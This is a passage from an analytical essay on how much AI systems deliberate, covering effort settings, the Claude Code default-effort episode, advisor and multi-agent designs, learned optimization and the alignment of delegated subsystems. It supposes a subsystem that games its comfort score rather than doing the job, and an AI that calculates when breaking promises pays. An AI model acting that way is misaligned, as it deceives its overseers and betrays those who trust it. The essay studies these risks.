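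Since October 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to start answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. This makes waiting less of a problem, much as Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter did by running a quick network before the slower ones. This approach works less well if the user acts on the first part of the answer and a later part contradicts it.

### Claude's adaptive thinking

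Anthropic leaves more of the decision to the model. Its July 2026 guide for developers describes *adaptive thinking*, in which Claude decides on each request whether to reason before answering and for how long. Claude may skip reasoning for a simple factual question and reason at length about a difficult bug. On some older models, developers instead set a budget of thinking tokens.

Developers can still influence the decision through an effort setting:

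| Effort setting | What Claude does |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Thinks as little as possible and skips it on simple tasks |
| Medium | Thinks moderately and may skip it on simple questions |
| High (the default) | Almost always thinks, and thinks deeply on complex tasks |
| Extra high | Always thinks deeply |
| Max | Always thinks, with no constraint on depth |

The effort setting changes how much Claude tends to think but doesn't guarantee a specific number of tokens. A separate limit caps the thinking and the answer together, so a model that thinks for too long can run out of tokens before it finishes answering. When this happens, Anthropic advises developers to raise the limit if the reasoning was useful and to lower the effort if it wasn't.

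Anthropic's system stores its processing of a conversation and reuses it when the next message arrives. Changing the effort setting partway through makes some of this stored work unusable, so the system has to process that text again. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping one setting for a whole conversation. If a single message needs less thought, the developer can add a sentence asking Claude to answer directly, which leaves the stored work intact.

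Developers pay for every token of reasoning, even though they see at most a summary of it, so they have a reason to lower the effort when thinking doesn't help. Anthropic earns more from developers when Claude thinks more. With subscribers who pay a fixed monthly price, extra thinking only adds to Anthropic's costs.

### When Claude Code started thinking less

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows what can happen when a company lowers the default effort. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic set the default to high when it introduced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The longer thinking also used up their allowances faster.

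On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. After users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

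The lower default can't explain every complaint, because two other faults overlapped with the episode or followed it. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Then, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, usually, no more than 100 in its final response. In one later test, this instruction lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

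Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes some of the complaints. An analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, found that Claude was reading fewer files before editing code and making more mistakes. But according to the analysis, the change began in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort level. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misinterpreted some of the data, because Anthropic had also stopped showing users the full reasoning. A research manager at Microsoft found Claude careless even at maximum effort, so the lower default couldn't have caused that carelessness.

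The best evidence about the default is therefore Anthropic's decision to reverse it and its own finding that medium effort was slightly worse. The company hasn't published how many more errors the default caused for users. Nolan also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, but the company has denied making its models worse to cope with demand.

### Who bears the cost of too little thought

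Suppose extra thinking on a programming task costs 10 cents of computation and lowers the chance of a mistake by two percentage points. If a mistake costs the user $20 in lost time, the thinking is worth 40 cents and should go ahead. But a company that charges a fixed monthly price saves 10 cents by skipping it, even though this costs the user 40 cents on average.

Fixed prices can also encourage too much thinking. A subscriber who can choose any effort setting has a reason to choose the highest even if the extra thinking is worth only a cent to them, because the company pays the 10 cents it costs. Usage limits and waiting times discourage this. A developer who pays by the token pays for the thinking and also bears the consequences of mistakes, so they have a better reason to balance the two.

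Companies do have some incentive to avoid mistakes, since dissatisfied customers may leave. That incentive seems to have worked fairly well with Claude Code, where the lower default lasted 34 days. Programmers often discover a mistake when they run the code, and many use the product all day. Someone who asks a single question about a pension and gets a hasty, wrong answer may not discover the mistake for years, and may never connect it with how little the model thought.

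Users can also get less thinking than they asked for. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings on 10 January 2026 because people preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it under the same label until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

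A lower default can save a company money, but it also spares users some waiting, and Anthropic lowered its default after users complained about the wait. However, Nolan reports that in mid-April, Pro subscribers using the desktop version of Claude or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, couldn't change the default. Most people who could change it didn't, so whoever sets the default decides for most users.

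### A cheap model that asks for advice

Products also divide work between models. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets one of its cheaper models, Sonnet or Haiku, consult the more expensive Opus. The cheaper model does the whole task, including running programs and writing the answer. When it meets a decision that it can't reasonably make alone, it calls Opus, which receives the work so far and sends back a plan, a correction or advice to stop. The reply is usually only 400 to 700 tokens long, and the developer can limit how often the cheaper model calls Opus.

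Unlike a cascade, which escalates the whole task, this arrangement has the cheaper model continue the task after it gets advice. The cheaper model still has to detect when it needs help.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that on a set of programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus 4.6 adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Adding an expensive adviser can hardly save money by itself, so the saving may come from the test conditions. Sonnet could use adaptive thinking when it worked alone, but with an adviser it had thinking turned off and received special instructions. The result therefore doesn't show how much advice adds to a model that also thinks.

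Anthropic turned thinking off throughout another test, in which the models had to find obscure information on the web. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, answered 19.7% of the questions correctly alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus. With advice, it scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less per task, or about a fifth as much per correct answer. But it still got nearly six in ten questions wrong, so it would be a poor bargain for anyone who can't tell which answers to discard.

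### An expensive model that directs cheaper ones

Work can also go in the other direction, from an expensive model to cheaper ones. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a system in which Opus 4 planned a research task and divided it between several copies of the cheaper Sonnet 4, which searched at the same time and reported back. If someone wanted the names of every board member at dozens of companies, each copy could take a few companies. On Anthropic's internal research test, this system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone.

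The multi-agent system also used far more tokens. Such systems typically used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. In a test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the multi-agent advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, and the internal test doesn't show how well Opus would have done with the same number.

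The expensive model also needed guidance on how much to delegate. Early versions sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. Anthropic therefore added rules to the instructions, such as using one agent and three to ten searches or other actions to find a simple fact, and more than ten agents for complex research. These rules resemble the mail sorter's fixed order because the designers decided in advance how much effort each kind of task deserved.

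The two arrangements suit different work. A cheap model that requests advice makes sense when most of a task is routine and a few decisions are hard. An expensive model that directs helpers makes sense when it can split a task into separate parts and the result is valuable enough to justify the extra tokens. This second arrangement works poorly when every step depends on the one before, because the helpers would have to wait for each other. OpenAI has also adopted the second arrangement. Since October 2026, its GPT-6 Pro model has been able to use several agents on different parts of a task at once.

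### The case for small models

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that agents should use small models for most of their work and large ones only when necessary. Much of what an agent does is narrow and repetitive, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format, and developers can train a small model for it. The researchers estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. For three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls made to large ones.

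Suppose an agent makes 100 calls that cost 1 each, and 60 of them move to a model that costs one-twentieth as much per call. The total cost falls from 100 to 43. The large model makes only 40% of the calls but accounts for 93% of the remaining cost.

The estimates of replaceable calls are the researchers' judgements and don't come from running the agents with small models. NVIDIA also has an interest in the conclusion because it develops small models and sells chips for personal computers and robots that can't run the largest models. Small models reduce the computation for each task, but they could still increase demand for chips if cheaper agents lead people to use many more of them.

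Haiku's results only partly support the argument. A small model could run a whole research task at a low price, but it needed advice from a much larger model to answer even two in five questions correctly.

### Robots that run at two speeds

A robot carrying a glass can't stop controlling its hand while it thinks. In February 2025, the American company Figure described Helix, a system that deals with this by running two neural networks at once. The slower one, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the camera images and a spoken instruction, such as to put away the groceries. Seven to nine times a second, it updates its summary of what the robot should do. The faster one, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest summary with new images and adjusts the robot's arms, hands, head and upper body 200 times a second.

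The fast network therefore makes about 25 adjustments for every update from the slow one. If the glass starts to slip, the fast network can tighten the grip without waiting for a new summary. But if the person asks for a different glass, the hand may continue towards the old one for about an eighth of a second.

The slow network makes about 4% of the updates but does most of the computation. If each update uses every parameter once, the slow network handles 56 billion parameters a second, or 78% of the total, and the fast network handles 16 billion. The real share could differ because the two networks also process different amounts of data at each update.

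Helix runs both networks all the time at rates that Figure chose in advance, so it doesn't have to decide when to think. This avoids the mistakes a router can make, but the slow network uses just as much computation when the robot is doing something easy. The slow network also doesn't deliberate in the full sense, since it can produce its summary without writing out reasoning or comparing plans.

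### How much use goes to reasoning

Altman's figures are from August 2025, before OpenAI withdrew the router, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for 2026. OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies. Its December 2025 study of 100 trillion tokens found that reasoning models' share of the service's traffic rose from almost none at the start of that year to more than half by the end.

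The study counted every token that passed through models able to reason, including the users' own text and answers written without much thought, so the share of tokens used for reasoning was smaller than this figure. OpenRouter's customers are also mainly developers, who use models differently from people chatting with ChatGPT.

Even an accurate count of the requests that use reasoning would be a poor measure of how much computation goes to reasoning. If 7% of messages got 5,000 tokens of reasoning and every message got a 300-token answer, reasoning would make up 54% of the tokens the model writes.

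Companies could publish better figures, since they already record what they need. Anthropic, for example, tells developers how many thinking tokens each response used. Outsiders can't easily collect such figures themselves, because ChatGPT doesn't always show that it has reasoned. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says that users might not see any sign of reasoning when GPT-5.5 automatically switched to a reasoning model and the reasoning was brief.

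Better usage figures still wouldn't show how much thinking is worthwhile. Under 1% of free users chose reasoning when they had to select it themselves, and 7% got it when a router could choose for them. Their questions are unlikely to have become that much harder; the menu, the price of a subscription and people's patience all affected the result. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and a button for reasoning. If they now use reasoning more, it could be because it helps them more, it has become faster, or the button is easier to find.

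## Arguments: would a highly capable AI reason explicitly about most of what it does?

How often today's AI products reason depends on menus, prices and default settings as well as on whether the reasoning helps. A more general argument leaves these aside and predicts that a highly capable AI would rarely reason explicitly about what it does:

1. Most of the tasks such a system gets resemble tasks it has met before.
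2. On a familiar task, a trained response uses less computation than deliberation and works about as well.
3. A rational agent doesn't pay for thought that changes nothing.
4. Therefore, a highly capable and rational AI would rarely reason explicitly about what it does.

The conclusion could be about written reasoning, internal search, or reasoning about final goals, and the premises are more convincing for some of these than for others.

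### Written reasoning

Agents meet the same kind of task much more often than the exact same task. A bookkeeper adds up columns of figures every day but seldom sees the same column twice. She has learned to work through each one in steps. GPT-6 Astra presumably saw many sudoku puzzles in training, yet it failed most of the ones it was tested on when it had to answer immediately. A system may therefore write out its reasoning on a task because the task is familiar, since training has taught it that such tasks need working out.

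An immediate answer nearly always uses less computation than a reasoned one, but it is the better choice only when the computation saved is worth more than the loss from extra errors. As computation gets cheaper, that saving is worth less, so an immediate answer is less likely to be the better choice, however familiar the task is.

The premise about useless thought follows almost directly from the value of computation, but it describes rational agents, and real systems aren't fully rational. In Fan and colleagues' token exams, models used nearly a third of their tokens in one set of exam papers on questions they couldn't solve. At its default effort setting, Claude almost always thinks before it responds to a developer, so if we count requests, the conclusion is already false for one leading system. Perhaps Claude thinks too much, or perhaps thinking now takes so little time and compute that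 it's worth doing on nearly every request.

An agent can write some reasoning on every request and still deliberate on only a small share of its decisions. To fix a bug, for example, a programming agent has to decide which files to open, which lines to change, what to call a new variable and which tests to run. It may reason at length about the cause of the bug and then make most of these choices without further thought.

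### Internal search

To judge how often a system searches internally, we need to distinguish search from a simple reaction. On one definition, a deliberation generates candidate proposals, promotes some and demotes others, and turns the outcome into action. A reaction is the special case with only one candidate. By this definition a thermostat reacts, while the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained deliberates, because it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, even though it never explores the opponent's replies.

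This definition also helps explain how training can turn deliberation into reaction. Suppose a system always recognises a good proposal. If one proposal in ten is good, the system has to generate 29 for a 95% chance of finding a good one. If half are good, it needs five. If 95% are good, it needs only one and no longer has to compare proposals.

The argument that a capable agent will deliberate less to save computation is weak inside a neural network, because a single pass takes the same number of steps whether or not the network uses them to search among options. But search does use capacity, since the layers and parameters it occupies aren't available for anything else. Whether a network learns to search therefore depends on whether search is the best use of that capacity.

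Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed when this would be so in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). In a simple model of theirs, training can do a fixed amount of work, *P*, on a system that has to handle *N* kinds of situation. It can make separate rules of thumb for each kind. Or it can use part of the work, *f*(*x*), to build a search procedure that contributes *x* in every situation. Each situation then benefits from:

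(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a search procedure that contributes *x* takes *x*<sup>2</sup> to build. With two kinds of situation, the best procedure contributes 1 and raises the total for each situation from 500 to only 500.5. With 20 kinds, the best procedure contributes 10 and raises the total from 50 to 55. Varied situations favour search because training has to build the procedure only once but has to build separate rules of thumb for each kind of situation.

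Hubinger and colleagues identify other influences on whether a network learns to search. Training that favours simple programs will tend to favour search, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules, while training that penalises long running times will tend to favour rules. A network also has less need to learn search when its designers have already supplied a search procedure, as they did for AlphaZero. Leela's network learned to look ahead even though it had a separate search.

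Language models learn from extremely varied text, so this reasoning makes them good candidates for learned search. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before it began the line, which is at least a simple case of planning. However, a network with a fixed number of layers can follow only a short chain of steps in each pass. Researchers have found internal look-ahead in selected puzzles and poems, and nobody knows how common it is elsewhere. Still, "rare" would be a poor guess, because the saving that was supposed to make search rare mostly doesn't exist.

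### Final goals

The argument works best for reasoning about final goals. A surgeon doesn't ask herself before each stitch whether she wants the patient to live. She would give the same answer every time, so asking would only slow her down. An AI that books flights or checks contracts has the same reason not to reconsider its goals on each task, even if the flight or contract is unlike any it has seen.

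An agent could still benefit from occasionally reconsidering its goals, because the result applies to every later decision. Suppose this takes 1,000 units of computation and has a 1% chance of revealing a change that would improve each of the agent's next million tasks by one unit. The expected gain is 10,000, so the agent should do it once. It shouldn't do it again before every task, since a second look so soon would probably reveal nothing new.

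Reasoning about final goals could therefore be rare by any measure. In this example, the thousand units are a tiny part of what the agent uses over a million tasks. By contrast, with written reasoning on hard problems, a few decisions can use most of the computation.

### One general system or many specialised ones

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services that each perform a limited task. Most arguments about advanced AI instead assume a single agent that pursues its goals across many kinds of work. In Drexler's proposal, some services translate or design, others interpret requests, test systems or monitor them in use, and one develops new services. Together, they could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could do, although no single service would need to pursue goals in the world at large.

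This picture supports the premise that most tasks recur, since a specialised service repeatedly sees the same kind of task. Most components also don't need to consider final goals, which stay with the people who use them. But there could still be a lot of deliberation. A service that plans delivery routes, for example, might search for solutions all day. Drexler also separates learning from competence, so much of the thinking about new kinds of task would happen while a person or service develops a system to do them.

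Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services would probably come first but that unified agents would eventually overtake them. One of his reasons is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote, so it is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay.

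Ngo also points out that people use many of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system. That system could also learn a new task quickly, without waiting for somebody to develop a service. For a collection of services to handle unfamiliar work, something would have to decide how to combine them, which would require a broad understanding of the world.

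The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which also quotes another critic, Rohin Shah. Shah expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one. He thought deep learning had shown that a system trained as a whole works better than one assembled from parts. Hanson replied that people have often made the same mistake about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but firms usually buy what they can specify in a contract and make only what needs close coordination. He thought even the best learning systems had a lot of internal structure and larger ones would need more.

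Language models changed this dispute because developers no longer had to train a separate system from scratch for each task. Suppose training a specialised system costs 100 units, while a general model costs 1,000 to train and then 1 to adapt to each task. The general model is cheaper for eleven or more tasks. For 500 tasks, it costs 1,500, while the specialised systems cost 50,000.

The critics were right that shared abilities would make general training efficient. Drexler's picture describes how these models are used better than how they are trained, since one model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, each as a separate service. Specialised systems also remain attractive for frequent, narrow tasks, because a small model costs less to run. Belcak and colleagues argue for using small models in agents on these grounds.

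General models also make a new task less likely to require deliberation. A specialised system has no useful response to a task outside its training, but a general one can often answer by combining things it learned for other purposes. For example, a good model can write a limerick about tax law at once, even though the request may be new. When a new task does require deliberation, a general model can do it while the user waits. In Drexler's picture, more of that work would happen earlier, when the service was being developed. The dispute is therefore partly about when deliberation happens and which part of the system does it, so resolving it wouldn't settle how much deliberation there will be.

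### Reasons to expect more deliberation than in people

People have little working memory and can follow only one or two trains of thought at a time, so they often rely on rules of thumb where calculation would give a better result. Friendship may be an example. On one view, people would lie and calculate their own advantage much more often if they had the mental capacity. Both take effort, and other people can notice the mistakes, so caring about one's friends works about as well. An AI with more capacity might calculate where people are loyal.

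Suppose keeping a promise is best in 98 cases out of 100, and breaking it in each of the other two would gain 50 units of value. Checking each promise is then worth 1 unit on average. If checking takes a person effort equivalent to 5 units, she should keep her promises without thinking about it, but a machine that can check for the equivalent of 0.1 has a reason to do so every time.

This calculation leaves out how other people respond. If they know that an agent reconsiders every promise, they will trust it less, and the loss of trust could easily exceed 1 per promise. An agent might therefore do better to follow the rule even if the calculation took no effort. Extra capacity removes only one of the reasons for loyalty, at least as long as others can tell how the agent decides. An agent might also care about other people for their own sake, in which case its decision wouldn't depend only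 on its personal advantage.

Even a very capable system will need some approximations, because some calculations will still take too much time or computation. It might have a range of methods between a quick rule and a full calculation, and use whichever suited the case. It would then be more informative to ask how much the system deliberates than whether it does.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues more broadly that AI systems perform better when they can control their own computation, for example by choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to work on it, what to look up and which examples to learn from. Much of his evidence comes from machine-learning research of the 2010s, and some techniques that were experimental then are now routine. Claude's adaptive thinking, for instance, lets the model choose how long to reason.

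Gwern explains the benefit by noting that most cases are easy to predict or far from the point where the decision would change. More computation on those cases would be wasted, so a system that chooses well can save it for the hard ones. His argument supports giving systems control over their thinking, but it also implies that they should think very little about most cases.

In one of his examples, each customer looks at two queues picked at random and joins the shorter one. This makes the longest delays much shorter than if each customer joined a queue at random. Looking at a third queue adds a much smaller improvement. An agent might similarly get most of the benefit of deliberation from considering one alternative to its first idea.

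Gwern also argues that an AI that can take actions should do at least as well as one that can only give answers, because it can always choose not to act. By the same logic, a system that can deliberate should never do worse than one that can't. But this holds only if the system has learned when not to deliberate, just as Gwern acknowledges that an AI must learn when not to act. Otherwise, having the choice can make a system perform worse. In the token exam, all seven models scored higher on the longest papers when the researchers divided the tokens for them than when the models did it themselves.

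### Plans in brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a different reason to expect future AI to act from explicit plans. He expects a kind of AI, not yet invented, that would use the same basic learning methods as the human brain. It would learn mainly from rewards and have a model of the world that it could use for planning.

Byrnes asks why an AI produces an output that is part of a skilful plan to achieve something impressive. For today's language models, he attributes 99% of the answer to imitation, meaning that a person would have written something similar in the circumstances. For brain-like AI, he thinks 99% of the answer would be that the output is part of an explicit plan the AI wants to carry out, and that its past and present rewards explain why it wants to.

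Byrnes illustrates the claim about language models with partly invented numbers for a difficult proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10<sup>−50</sup>. Learning to predict text might raise this to 0.1%, training on human and AI preferences to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, learning to predict text accounts for about 95% of the improvement. He adds that this imitation could matter less if developers greatly expand the later training.

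Even if he is right about where a model's abilities come from, a model that learned by imitation can still deliberate. People calculate, compare options and revise their plans in writing, and a model that imitates this writing may do the same. In his own example, the step from 1% to 30% comes from the kind of training that developers use to improve written reasoning.

Byrnes's prediction about brain-like AI is also compatible with a lot of trained behaviour. He asks only about outputs that help to achieve something impressive, which leaves out most routine activity. One plan can also explain many actions without the agent deliberating on each, as when somebody decides to cycle to work and then rides there by habit. Human brains form habits as well as plans, and a system that learned as brains do would have reason to form habits too.

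### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

Unsolved problems are the clearest test of long deliberation, because no stored answer exists. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so people weren't directing each step.

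The three-hour average covers only the successes. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. If the failures also took three hours each, the model did about 32 hours of thinking in total for every problem on which it made progress.

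Those failed attempts weren't necessarily a mistake. The physicist von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, remarks that nobody quite knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it. If one attempt in 11 succeeds and nobody can tell in advance which, all 11 are worth making as long as a success is worth more than the effort they take together. A system that works on open problems will therefore do a lot of thinking that changes nothing, and it can still be rational. The third premise rules out only thought that the agent could have expected to be useless.

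Von Hippel had challenged AI companies to attempt a calculation in theoretical physics that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice. Claude completed it within about a month. Long calculations like this one are another kind of work for which having a familiar method isn't enough, because somebody still has to carry it out.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is weaker evidence about what an AI would choose to think about, because a person chose the direction before the AI did much of the deliberation. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced"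 him near the end.

Deliberation on a new problem can also produce a method for familiar ones. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Many planning and scheduling problems can be rewritten in this form. Computer scientists widely assumed that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and a computer-checked proof confirms it.

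The method may still be too slow to use, since a running time that grows more slowly than an exponential can be enormous. But future systems won't have to rediscover it. They can learn it in training or look it up, then use it as a step in solving other problems. Solving a problem by deliberation tends to remove the need to deliberate about it again, so a system that continues to deliberate a lot needs a supply of new problems.

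Together, these results refute the strongest version of the claim, that training would make deliberation pointless for a capable AI. They don't show how often an AI would need to deliberate, because people chose the problems for being unsolved. Such problems may be a small share of a system's work, and the rest may be routine tasks like answering emails.

### Which version of the claim survives

A narrower claim still holds for written reasoning. An efficient and highly capable AI would reason in writing about a small share of its decisions, but those decisions would use much of its computation, and most of them would be new or important. The claim doesn't extend to internal search, which may be common because avoiding it would save nothing. Reasoning about final goals would probably be rare and use little computation, though it could matter a great deal when it happened.

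The claim about computation is the most secure. If an agent deliberates on 5% of its decisions, as in the earlier example, deliberation uses more than half the computation whenever it takes over 19 times as much as a trained response. Hard problems easily exceed this ratio, since three hours of thinking lasts as long as 3,600 three-second answers. Deliberation's share would become small only if training or better methods solved hard problems faster than people found new ones.

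Whether an agent deliberates about what is new or important depends on the third premise, that it is rational about its thinking. Evidence from present systems is mixed. Kassenaar's trained model saved long reasoning for harder problems, but the models in the token exam almost ignored how many points each question was worth. An AI could be excellent at solving problems and still waste much of its effort on the wrong ones.

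The claim that few decisions get deliberation depends on the other two premises, and the one about the resources deliberation uses seems more likely to be false. If computation becomes so abundant that the errors a second look prevents justify the computation it takes, a rational agent will take a second look at nearly everything. Deliberation would then be common and use a lot of computation in total. But abundant computation doesn't guarantee this outcome, because better training makes errors rarer, and a second look may then prevent too few to be worthwhile.

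The premise that most tasks recur could also hold for a whole system but fail for one model within it. In a cascade that escalates 15% of its tasks, the expensive model gets only the tasks the cheap model couldn't handle. It might deliberate on every one, even if the cascade as a whole deliberates on only that 15%. As companies pass more routine work to cheaper systems, their most capable models could come to reason explicitly about most of what they do, even though most of the work is done without deliberation.

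## Arguments: what delegation does to goals, control and oversight

An agent that delegates part of its work also has to pass on some version of its goal. A builder who orders a staircase gives the joiner measurements and a budget, but doesn't explain why the family wants a house. AI systems divide work in a similar way, between models or between parts of one model. Each part then has a narrower goal than the whole system, and somebody has to check whether the parts together still do what the owner wanted.

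### Parts that work against the whole

*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), part of the "Embedded Agency" series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem with a system that builds houses. The system shouldn't create a part whose only goal is good stairs, because the part should aim for stairs that suit the house. But if the part were given the whole goal, it would be a second house-builder, and dividing the work would have simplified nothing.

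Suppose the part can design a staircase of 4, 8 or 12 square metres, with comfort worth 10, 16 or 18 points. Each square metre also reduces the value of the rooms by 1 point. The middle staircase is best for the house, with a net value of 8 points, compared with 6 for each of the others. A part that counts only comfort will choose the largest. The system can correct this by deducting 1 point per square metre from the part's score, and the part then needs no information about bedrooms. But a fixed deduction would fail if the largest staircase took the space needed for the only bathroom.

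The charge also works only if the comfort figures are right. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the system has to get the part to do the job, not just to convince the system that it is doing it. A part that is scored by a comfort formula may find stairs that score well but trip people up. Demski and Garrabrant advise against relying on outsmarting a capable part. In this respect, an expensive model that directs cheaper helpers is in a better position than a cheap model that takes advice from an expensive one.

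They think the problem might not be very hard when people design a part completely, or when an AI sets a subgoal explicitly. A part that has ten seconds to produce a drawing, and no other way to affect anything, can do little damage whatever its goal is. The problem is harder when a part develops in training without anyone designing it. Such a part only had to be useful in training, and testing can't fully settle what it will do later. A program that has printed 1 a billion times might still print 0. Being certain from testing alone that a program will never print 0 might require running it for longer than any computable function of its length. Like the hardness results for metareasoning, this is about certainty in the worst case, so testing can still provide good evidence.

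*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own subsystems, whose goals it can set, from separate entities it employs, whose goals it can't simply change. For example, a company can rewrite its own software but can't rewrite what a contractor wants. Trained responses don't fit neatly into either category, because they belong to the agent but it may be unable to change them just by deciding to.

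### A new goal with an old response

Suppose a company's AI agent, trained to find the cheapest route, books 1,000 trips a year. It books 950 routine trips by trained response and deliberates on the 50 unusual ones. The company then tells it to put low emissions ahead of price, which changes the right choice for 300 of the routine trips. If the agent applies the new goal only when it deliberates, it will book the unusual trips correctly but get those 300 wrong, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

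If asked about its goal, the agent will state the new one. Its written reasoning will also show the new goal correctly applied 50 times, because the 300 mistakes were made without any written reasoning. A better test is to pick ten routine bookings at random and work each one out in full, which would miss the problem only about one time in 45.

The old goal can also affect deliberation. If training taught the agent which routes are worth considering, it may never consider a slow train, however carefully it compares flights. The trained response contains no written statement of its goal, so the company may have nothing to edit. The company can retrain the agent or make it deliberate on every trip until it has new habits, but both take computation.

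A language model has an advantage over the rat, because a new instruction in its prompt is part of the input to every pass. If its training included similar changes of goal, even its immediate answers can follow the instruction. But a goal in the prompt doesn't always change behaviour, as with the points in Fan's token exams.

### Bennett's case for freer parts

The examples of the stairs and the bookings suggest keeping parts under tight control. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that too much control from above makes a system worse at adapting. He defines intelligence as efficient adaptation, which needs few examples and little energy. He describes systems as stacks of layers, such as cells, organs and organisms, or a chip, a programming language and a model.

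He distinguishes three properties of such systems. *Abstraction* is how the layers relate to one another, *distribution* is how work is spread within a layer, and *delegation* is the level at which control and adaptation occur. A company that spreads a calculation over 1,000 chips has distributed the work without delegating in his sense, because no chip can change how it behaves. His definition is narrower than ordinary usage, which also counts handing a sum to a calculator as delegation.

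His main theorem, the Law of the Stack, limits how adaptable a layer can be. A policy constrains what a layer does, and Bennett calls it *weak* if it leaves many possibilities open. If the policy of one layer leaves *n* possibilities open, then for the layer above:

adaptability + number of correct outputs ≤ 2<sup>*n*</sup>

The limit is 8 when the lower layer has three possibilities and 4 when it has two. A rigid lower layer therefore restricts everything built on it, however well the upper layers learn.

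Bennett also argues that tight control can break a system apart. Suppose three hospital wards must agree on a time to change shifts. Ward A can change at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, ward B at 7, 8 or 9, and ward C at 8, 9 or 10, so 8 suits all three. If head office orders ward A to change before 8, no time suits all three. Wards A and B can still agree on 7, or B and C on 9, but the hospital can no longer act as a whole. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which, on some accounts, cells lose contact with the body's shared organisation and pursue their own goals.

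The theorem gives Bennett's conclusion only limited support. If a layer leaves just 100 possibilities open, the limit for the layer above is about 10<sup>30</sup>. An ordinary computer chip leaves far more than 100 open, so the theorem doesn't show that fixed chips hold today's AI back. It proves that a system at the limit can't improve without loosening a lower layer, but not that loosening one will help. Bennett describes his examples from armies and drone swarms as thought experiments and proposes tests that vary which layers can adapt. The results would count against him if systems with fixed hardware learned from as few examples, and with as little energy, as systems whose hardware also adapted.

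Bennett's measure also counts how many possibilities remain open, regardless of whose goals they serve. The freedom that helps a part deal with a surprise could also help it build the oversized staircase. He recommends the weakest constraints that still achieve the intended result, and he accepts that constraints can be too loose. This advice is reasonable, but the designer still has to work out which constraints are necessary.

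### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) also compares AI with biology but doesn't recommend a single design. In the brain, prediction developed to improve control. Circuits in the spine and brainstem keep the body upright and breathing, while higher circuits select actions. Newer circuits mostly adjust the older ones instead of replacing them, and each level gets its own feedback from the body's actions.

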